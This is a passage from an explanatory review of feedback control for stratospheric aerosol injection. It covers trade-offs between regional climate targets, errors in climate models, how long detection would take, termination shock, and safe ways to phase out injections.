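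Strategy k provides a share xk of the cooling, and variable i has weight wi. The coefficient βki is the change in variable i that would remain, per degree of cooling, if strategy k provided all the cooling. The search considered only mixtures that restored the global mean temperature without negative injections.

Five targets were almost compatible: global temperature, the two temperature contrasts, the rain belt and September Arctic sea ice. The remaining errors were smaller than the uncertainty from natural variability. Global rainfall was again hard to combine with the other targets. Injecting at 60° in both hemispheres nearly restored global temperature and global rainfall together, which injecting at Lee and colleagues' four latitudes could not do. It worked by leaving the tropics, where most rain falls, too warm, and no strategy could meet these two targets and any of the others.

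Meeting global targets may still leave large errors in particular places, so Brody and colleagues also minimised the errors in every grid cell:

J = γ × (mean squared temperature error) + (1 − γ) × (mean squared rainfall error)

In this formula, γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Varying it across that range traces a curve called a Pareto front, along which neither error can fall without the other rising. Giving rainfall all the weight produced a strategy that undercooled the tropics and overcooled the poles.

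A γ of one-half would not be neutral either, because it would treat an error of 1°C as exactly as bad as an error of 1 mm of rain a day, an equivalence that depends on the choice of units. Dividing each error by the local natural variability avoids this problem, and Brody and colleagues got similar results that way. But this also weights some places more heavily, because a given change counts for more where the climate usually varies little.

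The optimisation produced only small improvements. At about 1°C of cooling, the difference between the strategy that best restored local temperatures and the existing three-target strategy was near the limit of what the researchers could detect with three simulations of each. People might not notice the difference in the real world, where they could observe only one outcome. Rainfall could improve somewhat more, but probably by too little to matter in the first decades. Not injecting at the equator barely changed the results and used about 3 Tg less sulfur dioxide a year.

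This is reassuring for negotiators who can't agree on the exact mix of latitudes, because the differences they are arguing over might be unobservable for a long time. It doesn't help settle how much to cool, since every strategy on the curve held the same global temperature. When Brody and colleagues later compared two climate models, they traced the difference in the best latitudes mainly to the models' patterns of greenhouse warming, not to their responses to SAI.

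### Meeting the surface targets while the ocean warms

A controller can meet every target and still miss an important change in the climate. In *Persistent Polar Ocean Warming in a Strategically Geoengineered Climate*, Fasullo, Tilmes and colleagues (2018) examined a large set of simulations that used the four injection latitudes and three temperature targets of the 2017 design. The controllers met their surface temperature targets, but the polar oceans continued to warm. Fasullo and colleagues warn that this could keep ice melting and sea level rising, though more slowly.

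The lead author told Carbon Brief, in *Solar geoengineering may not cool the oceans, study says*, that rainfall is part of the cause. The aerosol could reduce rainfall in some regions, which could alter the ocean's circulation.

For a low-lying country, sea level may matter more than the global mean temperature. A controller that receives only surface temperatures can't detect or correct errors in deeper ocean heat, which contributes to sea level rise. Adding ocean heat as a target would let it do so, but would probably make it somewhat less accurate on another target.

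### Which past climate, and is colder worse?

Most of these studies try to restore a past climate, but they choose different ones. The 2017 controller aimed for conditions around 2020. Lee and colleagues used the average for 2010–2030, Brody and colleagues used 2008–2027, and the first proposal for reinforcement learning measured its reward relative to preindustrial conditions. Ban-Weiss and Caldeira described their goals as somewhat arbitrary.

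The choice of baseline can determine whether a simulated world counts as too dry or too wet. In the 2017 run, global rainfall ended up below its 2020 level but above its preindustrial level.

A later baseline also reduces the conflict. If A and B agree to undo only the second of their two degrees of warming, the best amount with equal weights falls from 1.2 units to 0.6, and both errors halve, to 0.4°C too warm for A and 0.2°C too cold for B. But these errors are measured from a warmer target, and anyone already suffering from the first degree would see the later baseline as a way of dismissing the damage.

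Squared errors also penalize a degree too cold as much as a degree too warm. *Regional Disparities in Solar Radiation Management Impacts* (Heyen, Wiertz and Irvine, 2015) focuses on the assumption behind this, common in the research, that any departure from a past climate harms every region. But a hot country might welcome temperatures below its old average, and a cold one might prefer to keep some of its warming.

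In the example, changing only B's preferences changes the best amount, even though the climate responds in the same way. If B is hot and doesn't mind being cooler than before, 2 units would give A exactly what it wants without harming B. If B instead considers each squared degree of its own overcooling twice as harmful as each squared degree of A's remaining warmth, the best amount is about 1.11 units, close to B's own choice.

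People within a region can also want different climates. Ricke notes that Indigenous peoples in the Arctic may want to preserve the summer sea ice their way of life depends on, while shipping companies may prefer an ocean without it. A single Arctic target would have to favor one group or be a compromise between them.

### Area, people or money

Climate scientists usually weight errors by area, because that is how they calculate global averages. Under this rule, Canada would count nearly 70 times as much as Bangladesh. Weighting by population would make Bangladesh count about four times as much as Canada, and weighting by economic output would put Canada ahead again, by about five to one. Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Keith tried all three and called them ecocentric (area), egalitarian (population) and utilitarian (output).

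The labels are debatable. Weighting by output counts a dollar lost in a rich country the same as a dollar lost in a poor one, although a poorer person usually suffers more from losing it. A utilitarian who cares about wellbeing could therefore argue for giving poor countries more weight than their output implies.

Another option is to estimate incomes directly instead of comparing the climate with a past one. *Climate econometric models indicate solar geoengineering would reduce inter-country income inequality* (Harding, Ricke and colleagues, 2020) combined historical evidence on climate and economic growth with simulations that either held the global temperature steady or overcooled it. In every version of its economic model, income inequality between countries was lower with solar geoengineering than without it.

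This result runs against the common worry that solar geoengineering would make poor countries poorer still, but it's a weak basis for setting weights. Harding and colleagues found that the effects on income per person varied widely and depended on the model. Average income also leaves out much of what people would lose if a monsoon failed or sea ice disappeared. And inequality between countries could fall even if some of them ended up worse off.

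### Voting and compensation

Voting on the weights seems fairer than leaving them to an engineer, but any voting rule also has to decide how much each region counts. For a later set of simulations, Ricke calculated a "democratically selected" amount of aerosol by averaging the amounts that would suit each region best. Each region could have one vote, or votes could be weighted by population or economic output.

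In the two-region example, injecting the average of the preferred amounts, 1.5 units, leaves A 0.5°C too warm and B 1°C too cold. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If B falsely claimed to want no injections, the average would fall to 1 unit, the amount B actually wants.

Majority voting on a single amount resists this trick, but it ignores how badly the losers do. If two regions like A and one like B voted, 2 units would win. B would end up 2°C below its old temperature, as far from its target as if nobody had injected anything. If the regions voted on amounts for several latitudes at once, there may be no stable winner, because for every proposal there can be another mix that a majority prefers.

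Compensation could soften these results. Suppose, for illustration, that squared errors measure damage in money. Raising the amount from 1 unit to 1.2 reduces A's damage from 1 to 0.64 and increases B's from 0 to 0.16. A gains 0.36, so it could pay B 0.25 and both would be better off.

But the two sides would first have to agree on whose preferred climate is the starting point. A has to pay for more if B has a right to its preferred amount, and B has to pay for less if A has a right to its own. They would also have to put a price on the damage, which brings back the problem of comparing rich and poor, and work out which damage the injections had caused. In the simulation described at the start, the effect on South Asia's annual rainfall was still not statistically significant in 2100, so a payment for lost rain would probably have to rest on a model's estimate, which would be harder to defend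 to voters in the paying country. Some losses in the receiving country, such as a way of life built on sea ice, may have no acceptable price.

### Would moderate cooling avoid the conflict?

Much of the conflict comes from trying to cancel all the warming. In the two-region example, both regions benefit from every injection up to 1 unit, and B starts to lose only after that. Supporters of moderate cooling argue that the real climate is similar, so offsetting only part of the warming would leave very few places worse off.

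The strongest evidence comes from simulations with HiFLOR, a climate model detailed enough to represent tropical cyclones, and 12 other models. Researchers simulated using solar geoengineering to halve the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. In HiFLOR, this offset most of the increase in cyclone intensity. When results were averaged over the large regions that the UN's climate panel uses to study extremes, no region had worse temperature, water availability, extreme heat or extreme rainfall than with doubled carbon dioxide alone. In individual grid cells, extreme rainfall or water availability was worse on less than 0.4% of the land surface, which is at most about 600,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Ukraine.

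These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that solar geoengineering mostly moves harm from one region to another, but they have limits. The HiFLOR experiment dimmed the sun instead of adding aerosol, so it left out the stratospheric heating that aerosol would cause. Its main measures included annual rainfall minus evaporation but not annual rainfall itself, which the researchers considered a poorer guide to water availability. That choice is reasonable, but annual figures cannot show whether the rain falls in the growing season.

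The comparison was also with a world with the same carbon dioxide and no geoengineering. The changes in rainfall would look worse against a world that reached the same temperature by cutting emissions.

Earlier studies did find places that were worse off. In Ban-Weiss and Caldeira's simulations, these were the latitudes around 15° north. Ricke found that no scenario left summer rainfall in Southeast Asia or western North America closer to its old level than it was under warming alone. But these simulations were designed to offset nearly all the warming, so they don't directly contradict the HiFLOR results.

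Whether a smaller dose would help such places depends on why they lose. In some, the aerosol may push rainfall back past its old level, as it does B's temperature in the example, and a smaller dose would fix that. In others, the aerosol may push rainfall further in the same direction as greenhouse gases do. Ricke found that regional responses were roughly proportional to the amount of aerosol, though the rainfall data were noisy. If that is right, half the dose would do the second group about half the harm, but they would still be worse off than with no aerosol.

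Moderate cooling also has to work if the climate is more sensitive than expected. In *Effectiveness of Stratospheric Solar-Radiation Management as a Function of Climate Sensitivity*, Ricke, Rowlands and colleagues (2012) found that SAI was worse at stabilising regional climates in versions of their model that warmed more. Even in those versions, it reduced the average regional rate of temperature change by more than 90% and that of rainfall change by more than 50%. Slower change gives farmers and ecosystems longer to adapt, whether or not regions agree on an ideal climate.

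They would still have to agree on where to stop. One unit of injection returns B to its old temperature but leaves A 1°C too warm, so A has reason to ask for another unit and B does not.

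## When the model behind the controller is wrong

The designers of a controller need a climate model to estimate how the climate will respond, and every climate model has errors. Feedback copes well when the model misjudges the strength of a response, such as how much a tonne of sulfur dioxide cools the planet. It copes badly when the model gets the direction of a response wrong or leaves out a process. It also copes badly when the instruments that supply the controller's data are faulty or missing, which can happen even if the model is perfect.

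An invented example shows how large the difference is. A region gets 10 mm a month less rain than its target, and the designers believe that more aerosol would bring more rain. Each year, the controller adds enough aerosol to remove half of the remaining shortfall, according to their model. If g is the real response divided by the expected one, the shortfall is multiplied each year by:

1 − 0.5g

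| Real response | g | Shortfall at the start (mm) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Opposite direction | −1 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 50.6 |

The example leaves out delays and natural variability. If the response is half as strong as expected, the controller still reaches its target, but slowly. If the response is in the opposite direction, the controller makes the drought worse and injects more as the shortfall grows.

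### A strategy designed in one model and run in another

The clearest test of how feedback handles a wrong estimate of strength is the blind test from the first section. In *Explicit feedback and the management of uncertainty in meeting climate objectives* (2014), Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues designed their strategy in HadCM3L and applied it in GISS ModelE2-R, which stood in for the real world. According to the press release *Scientists develop feedback technique to manage uncertainties in solar geoengineering* (2014), they ran the design model as often as they liked but ran each simulation in the stand-in exactly once, with no test runs to find out how it would respond. Kravitz explained in the release that if a real deployment used the wrong amount, "we wouldn't get to start over and try again".

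The task was to hold the global mean temperature steady by dimming the simulated sun while greenhouse gases rose moderately. The fixed schedule missed the target in the second model, but the PI rule met it in both. Feedback helped most when the researchers' estimate of the climate's sensitivity to dimming was inaccurate.

This is good evidence, because the single run rules out unreported retuning. But the task was easy in one important way, because less sunlight cools the world in any climate model, so the direction of the response was never in doubt. The experiment also had only one target and no aerosol, and it could not reveal an error that both models shared.

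With aerosol, the injections also interact with each other. MacMartin and Kravitz report that in CESM1(WACCM), at injection rates that cooled the world by 2°C, the effect of injecting at several latitudes together differed by about 20% from the sum of the separate effects. This difference made feedback necessary, but a simple rule could still handle it.

### The same targets with different injections

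Two versions of the same model can require very different injections. *Dependence of strategic solar climate intervention on background scenario and model physics* (Fasullo and Richter, 2023) compares GLENS, which used CESM1, with ARISE-SAI, which used its successor, CESM2. Both used the same algorithm, the same four injection latitudes and the same three temperature measures, and both largely met their targets. The controllers injected mostly at 30°N and 30°S and almost nothing at 15°S in CESM1, but overwhelmingly at 15°S and almost nothing at 30°N in CESM2. These shares stayed roughly constant from 2035 to 2069 while the cooling grew, so the amount of cooling probably doesn't explain the difference.

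Fasullo and Richter identify three main causes. One is that clouds respond directly to carbon dioxide, before the surface warms, and this response differs between the two versions. When carbon dioxide quadrupled with sea surface temperatures held fixed, the Northern Hemisphere in CESM1 absorbed 2.4 watts per square metre more sunlight than the Southern. In CESM2, the difference was 0.4, so the north needed less extra shading.

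The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards, strengthened in GLENS, bringing more heat to the North Atlantic, but weakened in ARISE-SAI.

The remaining cause is a difference between the emissions scenarios. Sulfate pollution from industry cools the climate, mainly in the north, and it fell faster in the GLENS scenario. Even a perfect climate model would give the wrong injections if its users misjudged how quickly countries would clean up their air. Fasullo and Richter therefore recommend that any SAI strategy come with well-defined targets for industrial emissions. They doubt that researchers can substantially narrow any of the three uncertainties in time for a deployment that aims to limit warming to 1.5°C.

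These results support using feedback to meet the three temperature targets, since the same algorithm found a suitable injection pattern in each version of the model. Planning with the wrong model could still be expensive. An operator who planned for CESM1's climate but faced CESM2's would have built airfields and bought aircraft for 30°N, then found that most of the injection was needed at 15°S.

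Fasullo and Richter note that both versions come from one modelling centre and share much of their physics, so unrelated models might disagree in other ways. They also think the contrast would have been less striking if the controllers had targeted only global mean temperature. But with a simpler target, models still disagree about where the cooling occurs. When several models injected equal amounts at 30°N and 30°S, CESM2 overcooled the Northern Hemisphere, another model cooled both hemispheres about evenly, and two others left the Arctic much too warm. Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026), in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, describe these differences as poorly understood.

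In their own experiment, two control algorithms with the same temperature targets had different effects on the Atlantic overturning circulation. They ran CESM2 for 150 years from preindustrial conditions while carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. Both algorithms could inject at the same four latitudes and had the same three temperature targets, but they chose the injection rates differently. One injected mostly at 15°S, which slowed the circulation's decline but didn't prevent it. The other injected mostly at 30°N and 30°S, and the decline stopped.

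Both simulations maintained the temperature targets, so T0, T1 and T2 didn't show that the simulated oceans were diverging. Feedback can't correct a difference it doesn't measure. Designers might also miss the difference beforehand, because the circulation changes slowly and most SAI simulations are short. ARISE-SAI lasted 35 years and GLENS about 80.

### How large the droplets grow

The strength of the cooling depends heavily on droplet size, for which past eruptions are the least useful guide. Modellers have checked their simulated aerosol against observations of Pinatubo, and Kravitz and colleagues describe CESM1(WACCM)'s performance in that test as excellent. But volcanic droplets typically last only one to two years, according to *Climate Response to Volcano-like Pulse Versus Sustained Stratospheric Aerosol Forcing*, so an eruption can test a model only over that period.

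No eruption has shown how large the droplets grow when sulfur is added every year for decades and the droplets also collide and merge. *Solar radiation modification* (SAPEA, 2024), an evidence review by a body of European academies for the European Commission, also calls eruptions imperfect analogues.

If droplet growth halved the cooling per tonne of sulfur, the controller would still reach its temperature target, but it would inject about twice as much sulfur. That would increase stratospheric heating and ozone loss, which also depend on the amount and size of the droplets. The controller would not correct for these side effects because it has no target for either.

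### When temperature is a poor guide

A rule that receives only temperatures responds to an eruption as it would to any other cold spell. Suppose a deployment is exactly on target when a volcano erupts at the start of year 1. It cools the world by 0.3°C that year, 0.2°C the next and 0.1°C the year after. The table applies the 2017 controller's gains to these errors and ignores the effect of the controller's corrections on the temperature.

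| Year | Temperature error (°C) | Sum of errors | Change in uniform AOD for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.0168 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.0196 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.0196 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.0168 |

The controller doesn't change the injections in year 1, when the volcanic layer is thickest. It cuts them most in years 3 and 4, after most of the volcanic aerosol has fallen out. The sum of past errors then keeps the injections too low until enough warm years have cancelled the cold ones. In this example, that would take six years at 0.1°C too warm, or three years at 0.2°C too warm.

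In simulations by Quaglia and colleagues, suspending the injections immediately after an eruption reduced the extra cooling. To do this, the operator would need information other than the annual temperature, such as satellite images of the eruption. The operator could also leave the volcanic years out of the running sum, but would then have to estimate how much of the cooling the volcano had caused.

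El Niño causes the opposite error, leaving extra aerosol in place after the warmth has passed. The operator can't point to a single dramatic event, because El Niños vary in size and blend into the rest of natural variability. MacMartin and Kravitz suggest that better models of the climate's dynamics might allow feedforward control to respond quickly to eruptions and to the known part of an El Niño cycle.

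Measuring the aerosol layer directly would separate some of these causes. If the world warmed while the layer's optical depth stayed the same, the operator could rule out thinning of the layer as the cause. If the satellite measuring the layer failed, the operator would have to hold injections at their last value or go back to relying on temperature. Unexpected droplet growth during the outage would show up only later, as a warm spell that might be mistaken for an El Niño.

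Faulty data can do more harm than missing data, because the controller responds to measurement errors as if they were real. If a change of instruments made the temperature record read 0.1°C too cold, a PI controller would warm the planet by 0.1°C and then register no error. If a new satellite read optical depth 10% too low, a loop that held the reading constant would make the aerosol layer about 11% thicker. That mistake would show up in the temperature record, but only after years of overcooling.

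### How long a region might wait for an answer

Scientists generally expect SAI in the tropics to cool the globe quickly, as Lo, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2018) note in *Best scale for detecting the effects of stratospheric sulphate aerosol geoengineering*. Establishing its effect on any one region would take much longer.

MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, used an emulator built from the 20 GLENS runs to estimate how long it would take to detect the climate response to SAI. In their main scenario, emissions are moderate and SAI holds warming at 1.5°C, which requires 1.7°C of cooling by the end of the century. They compared this world with one that is equally warm because it has less carbon dioxide. They counted a change as detectable when its signal-to-noise ratio reached one, meaning it was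 as large as the natural fluctuations around it.

Global mean rainfall passes the threshold after only 11 years, but in many regions local temperature and rainfall still haven't passed it in 2100. Rainfall minus evaporation passes the threshold over only 30% of the land area by the end of the century, according to the published abstract.

Simple statistics explain much of the wait. If a region's annual rainfall varies with a standard deviation σ, and SAI changes the average by δ, the number of years needed to see the change at two standard errors is roughly:

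n = (2σ / δ)²

This assumes independent years and a perfectly known average before the deployment. With a σ of 15% and a δ of 6%, the wait is 25 years. With a δ of 3%, it is 100 years, because halving the effect quadruples the time. The wait would be longer in a real region, because its average before the deployment is also uncertain and greenhouse gases are changing its rainfall at the same time.

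These results are partly reassuring. A change that stays hidden for decades is small compared with the wet and dry years people already live through. But a farmer who loses two harvests in a row can't be told whether SAI was to blame, and neither can the government. MacMartin and colleagues also didn't measure quite what that government would ask. It would want to know how much rain would have fallen without SAI, and since nobody can observe that world, the answer has to come from a climate model, possibly the one whose errors are in dispute. (A later section deals with liability for such harm.)

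The controller can also make it harder to tell whether SAI caused a drought. It injects more after a warm El Niño year, and El Niño brings drought to some regions. The record could therefore show heavy injections around the time of droughts that SAI did not cause. Anyone comparing injection rates with rainfall would first have to remove the effect of El Niño from both.

Slow detection also limits the controller. If an effect takes 50 years to distinguish from noise, a rule that tried to correct it within five years would mostly respond to weather.

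### What better measurement could add

MacMartin and Kravitz single out the deep ocean as poorly observed, although it governs much of the climate's behaviour over decades and longer. Records of ocean heat and the Atlantic overturning circulation that began well before a deployment would help detect the kind of divergence Lee and colleagues found.

On 3 December 2026, Kushnir and three co-authors argued that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools that any decision on SAI would need. One of them, Amyad Spector, also co-wrote the proposed safety requirements of Stardust, which hopes to sell such particles. Manufactured particles could be easier to distinguish from volcanic sulfate than injected sulfate droplets would be, which would help an operator measure the deployed layer. It would do little to help a region learn whether SAI had changed its rainfall, because most of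 the noise in rainfall data comes from the weather rather than the instruments.

### Possible safeguards

Engineers normally test a controller on the real system before relying on it. For SAI, a full-scale test would have to alter the climate for decades, so it would be a deployment. SAPEA's working group could not agree on how much usable evidence even a risky planetary-scale experiment would give policymakers.

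Starting small would limit the damage from a mistake. It would also show how the winds spread the droplets and how much optical depth a tonne produces at low rates. But by the formula above, a deployment one-fifth the size would take 25 times as long to reveal a regional effect proportional to the dose. A small deployment also couldn't test droplet growth at the high rates where simulations predict a serious loss of efficiency, so each increase would take the operator beyond the tested range. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that nobody can yet say whether the world could ever use SAI responsibly.

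More tests across models would be cheaper and carry no physical risk. *Identifying climate impacts from different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies in UKESM1* describes a feedback controller that injected aerosol away from the equator and reduced warming by about 3°C by the end of the century, with smaller regional errors than injection near the equator. The study calls for new comparisons of this approach between models. A harder version of the 2014 blind test would use aerosol instead of a dimmed sun, set several targets, and include an eruption and a satellite failure, both unknown to the designers. Few models are ready for this because most can't represent all the processes involved, according to Fasullo and Richter. A controller that passed in every model could still fail because of a process that all of them omit.

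A cap on how much the injections may change each year would slow a runaway mistake. In the example where rainfall responds in the opposite direction, limiting each year's change to the size of the first change would leave a shortfall of 30 mm after four years instead of 50.6 mm. The delay helps only if someone discovers the error in time, which could take decades for regional rainfall. The cap would also slow correct responses. The operator may need to suspend injections immediately after an eruption, so the cap would need an exception and an agreed rule for when it applies. If the controller kept adding up errors while the cap limited its response, it would probably overshoot afterwards.

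Emulators of several climate models could give an operator a range of predictions for each proposed injection. The operator could then refuse to steer by any variable that rose in some emulators and fell in others. MacMartin and Kravitz suggest a related method, in which the controller plans ahead with several models at once. Using several models would guard against some wrong-sign errors. But the range reflects only the models' disagreements, so it will be too narrow wherever they share a mistake. CIDER's accurate match to CESM2, the model it was fitted to, doesn't show whether CESM2 shares such a mistake.

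MacMartin and Kravitz wrote in their 2018 review that nobody had yet addressed how good the model has to be before a controller can safely rely on it.

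## What happens when the injections stop

Switching off stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) in response to a fault could do more harm than the fault itself. The aerosol falls out within a couple of years, but the greenhouse gases stay in the air. The world would then quickly experience masked warming, the warming that the aerosol layer had been preventing. The rapid rise in temperature after a large layer disappears is called termination shock.

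### The energy balance after a sudden stop

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre to the planet's energy balance. If an aerosol layer reflected the same amount, the temperature would hold steady. If the layer then vanished overnight, the planet would absorb about 3.7 watts per square metre more than it lost, and it would warm until it radiated the extra energy to space.

MacMartin and Kravitz give a formula for the warming after a sudden change in forcing:

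Warming after t years = (F / λ) × [1 − e^(t/τ) × erfc(√(t/τ))]

F is the change in forcing, and erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards 0. With the constants that an earlier section used for the climate model HadCM3L (λ = 1.2 watts per square metre per °C and τ = 13 years), the eventual warming is 3.7 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.1°C. After one year, the part in square brackets is 0.25, so the world has warmed by about 0.8°C. It has warmed by 1.4°C after five years and 1.7°C after ten, so almost half of the first decade's warming comes in the first year.

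A real aerosol layer would thin gradually. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) assumes an aerosol lifetime of one year, so the aerosol takes more than eight months to fall by half. Adding this decay to the example reduces the warming to less than 0.2°C after six months and about 0.4°C after one year. The decay therefore gives an operator some time to resume injections, but it makes little difference if the stop lasts, with warming of about 1.25°C after five years and 1.6°C after ten.

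### Sudden stops in climate models

*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management (termination effect)* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared sudden stops in eleven climate models. Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year while a dimmed sun offset the warming for 50 years, after which the sun returned to full brightness. Over the next decade, the models warmed on average about four times as fast as they did from rising carbon dioxide alone (range 2.4 to 7 times). The temperature gap between the runs with and without dimming shrank to 37% of its initial size in about six years. Arctic sea ice also retreated faster in all five models with usable ice data. The location of rainfall changes varied much more between models.

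How fast the world warms after injections stop depends heavily on the emissions scenario. McCusker, Armour and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, simulated 25 years of SAI under very high emissions, then removed all the aerosol in 2060. The simulated world warmed by 3.0°C per decade over the first five years and about 1.2°C per decade over the first twenty. Nearly half of the land that warmed over those twenty years also became drier, which would make it harder for good harvests in one region to make up for poor ones in another.

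They then used a simpler model to vary the emissions, when the injections stopped and the climate's sensitivity. With very high emissions, stopping after 20 years of SAI removed about 1 watt per square metre of masking, while stopping after 80 years removed more than 5. With strong emissions cuts, the loss stayed below about 2 watts per square metre however late the injections stopped, and warming over the next twenty years stayed below about 0.4°C per decade. Warming in the first few years depended mainly on how much forcing the aerosol had been masking, and climate sensitivity had little influence on it.

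Neither study included the gradual decay of the aerosol, so both exaggerate the warming in the first year or so. Both assume that nobody resumes the injections. For *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* (2024), Farley, MacMartin and colleagues simulated shorter gaps, an abrupt stop and a decade-long phase-out. According to SRM360's 2026 online explainer *What Is Termination Shock?*, a one-year interruption of a large deployment in that study reduced the cooling by about 20%, but the cooling soon recovered. When injections stopped permanently after some decades, temperatures took about ten years to return towards their level without SAI.

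Reflective's *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption* uses the same study's emulator for a smaller example. If SAI has cooled the world by 0.5°C after ten years and then stops, about 0.2°C of that cooling disappears within two years. That warming would be unwelcome, but it's far less than the several degrees in the most extreme simulations.

### How fast species would have to move

Many species can survive warming only by moving to places that are still cool enough. Ecologists measure the required speed as climate velocity:

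Climate velocity = warming per year / change in temperature per kilometre

If a region warms by 0.05°C a year and the temperature falls by 0.005°C for each kilometre towards the pole, a species has to move 10 km a year to stay at the same temperature. It might need to climb only a short distance on a mountainside, but it has to travel much further on a flat plain or in a tropical ocean, where temperature changes little from place to place.

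SESYNC's *Geoengineering Could Have Animals Running for Their Lives* describes a 2018 study in which Trisos and colleagues applied this measure to SAI. They used four climate models to simulate moderate emissions with 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide injected at the equator each year from 2020 to 2070, followed by an abrupt stop. During the next decade, the median climate velocity was 10.4 km a year on land and 12.8 km a year in the ocean, nearly three times as fast as under the same emissions without SAI. The land velocity was more than four times the recent observed speed and exceeded the average dispersal speed of 93% of the mammal species studied in the Americas.

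Over 29% of the land, the places with suitable temperatures and the places with suitable rainfall moved in very different directions, more than twice as fast as without SAI. Moving faster may not be enough for a plant that needs both, because it might have nowhere suitable to go.

These results are a strong warning about a sudden stop because the scenario offset only part of the warming. They don't predict how many species would die out, though, because climate velocity measures exposure, and some species can tolerate a wider range of temperatures or find a cool slope nearby. Trisos also told SESYNC that such a rapid start and stop might not be likely: "Hopefully any geoengineering project would start and end slowly". In the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, one of the study's researchers also notes that cooling could help some ecosystems threatened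 by heat.

### Would a stop last long enough?

Parker and Irvine argue that researchers had focused too much on the damage from termination shock and too little on its likelihood. A shock requires a large amount of cooling, a sudden stop, and a failure to resume injections for many months. Kosugi had earlier proposed that a stop should add no more than 0.2°C of warming per decade, and Parker and Irvine use this limit to calculate a rough threshold for the amount of cooling. About half of the eventual warming occurs in the first decade, so a deployment that masks up to about 0.4°C of warming could stop suddenly without exceeding the limit.

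For larger deployments, their case depends on backup capacity. A fleet of hundreds of aircraft at many airfields would be hard to destroy, and any country with spare aircraft could take over during the months before much warming occurred. They assume that a very large deployment would cost $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. The United States or China could pay for this alone even if a disaster wiped out 70% of its economy, using less than 1% of what remained. For comparison, they say Europe's output fell by 21% during the Second World War.

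Governments might also choose to stop, perhaps because they blamed SAI for a drought. Parker and Irvine think most opponents would still prefer a gradual phase-out. They compare them to opponents of a nuclear power station, who want it decommissioned safely, without a meltdown. If several countries could inject, one government could not end the cooling alone, because another could replace its share.

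Parker and Irvine acknowledge that this would also make it harder for people harmed by SAI to end it, especially if they were poor or had little political power. People also don't always take precautions they can afford. Parker and Irvine mention the failures that flooded New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina and the tsunami risk to the Fukushima nuclear plant.

Their argument is convincing for a local disaster or a strike by one country's pilots, but less so for a failure that affects every fleet at once. They concede that a cyberattack might cause such a failure. An attack like that would be easier if a single program set injection rates for all the airfields. Crews would need a way to keep flying a previously agreed schedule without that program.

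### A stop during another catastrophe

A war or pandemic severe enough to stop SAI everywhere might also destroy the ability to resume it. In 2013, Baum and colleagues called this a double catastrophe. As Parker and Irvine describe the argument, survivors of the first disaster would then face rapid warming, which could conceivably lead to human extinction.

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, call this danger latent risk because it stays dormant until something else goes wrong. After a nuclear war, for example, smoke could cool the world while the remaining aerosol cooled it further. When both cleared, the survivors would also face the warming that the aerosol had masked. Backup aircraft might not help if the war had destroyed airfields, or if governments needed every working aircraft to deliver food. A severe solar storm could also disable satellites, power grids and aircraft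 electronics on several continents at once.

Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would resume injections just because they could afford to. They cite an estimate that three billion more doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost $18 billion to $120 billion, yet production remained far too low.

Parker and Irvine reply to Baum and colleagues that SAI would not be unusual in this respect, since a global catastrophe would also disrupt farming and medicine. But that doesn't remove the concern, because SAI would be another system that the world could not safely lose. Both sides accept that a global catastrophe could cause termination shock and consider the danger small when SAI is masking little warming. They disagree mainly about how likely such a catastrophe is and how sensibly governments would behave in one.

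The probabilities are very uncertain. Tang and Kemp cite one model's estimate of a 0.9% annual chance of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and estimates of 0.46% to 20.3% for the chance of a large solar storm over roughly a decade. If the annual chance of such a war were 0.9% and stayed constant, the chance of at least one would be about 9% over ten years and 36% over fifty. Not every such war would end SAI, but rare events are more likely to occur during a longer deployment.

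### Shutting down a controller

An operator who distrusts the controller can disconnect it without stopping the injections. The operator can then keep the aircraft injecting at the last rate or reduce the injections over several years or decades.

The table continues the earlier example, in which the aerosol masks 3.7 watts per square metre. The illustrative calculations use the same formula and assume constant greenhouse gas concentrations. They leave out the aerosol's gradual decay, which would delay the warming by about a year.

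| Action | Warming after 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years | Warming in the fastest decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant halt | 0.8°C | 1.7°C | 2.3°C | 1.7°C |
| Hold at the last injection rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-year phase-out | Under 0.1°C | 1.3°C | 2.2°C | 1.3°C |
| Fifty-year phase-out | Under 0.1°C | 0.3°C | 1.9°C | 0.4°C |

A ten-year phase-out causes slow warming at first, but by the end of the decade it causes about three-quarters as much warming as an instant halt. Even with the fifty-year phase-out, warming exceeds 0.2°C per decade. Parker and Irvine suggest phasing out injections over 50 years for each degree of cooling, which would mean about 150 years in this example. An instant halt would be reasonable only for a small deployment, or in an emergency where the injections were doing more harm than the warming would.

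Holding the last rate looks perfect in the table because nothing else changes in the example. In practice, greenhouse gases might keep rising. If they added 0.04 watts per square metre a year, the world would warm by about 0.1°C in ten years and 1.0°C in fifty at a constant injection rate. The last rate might also be unusually high after an El Niño, or wrong because of the fault that led the operator to disconnect the program. An average of several earlier years would probably be a safer fallback. If a volcano erupted, someone would still have to decide whether to cut the injections.

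A hold is a good way to gain time for repairs, but it doesn't end the deployment. Ending it safely takes a long phase-out. The operator would need reliable measurements and a controller throughout, because a fixed schedule of cuts would have the same weakness as a fixed schedule of injections.

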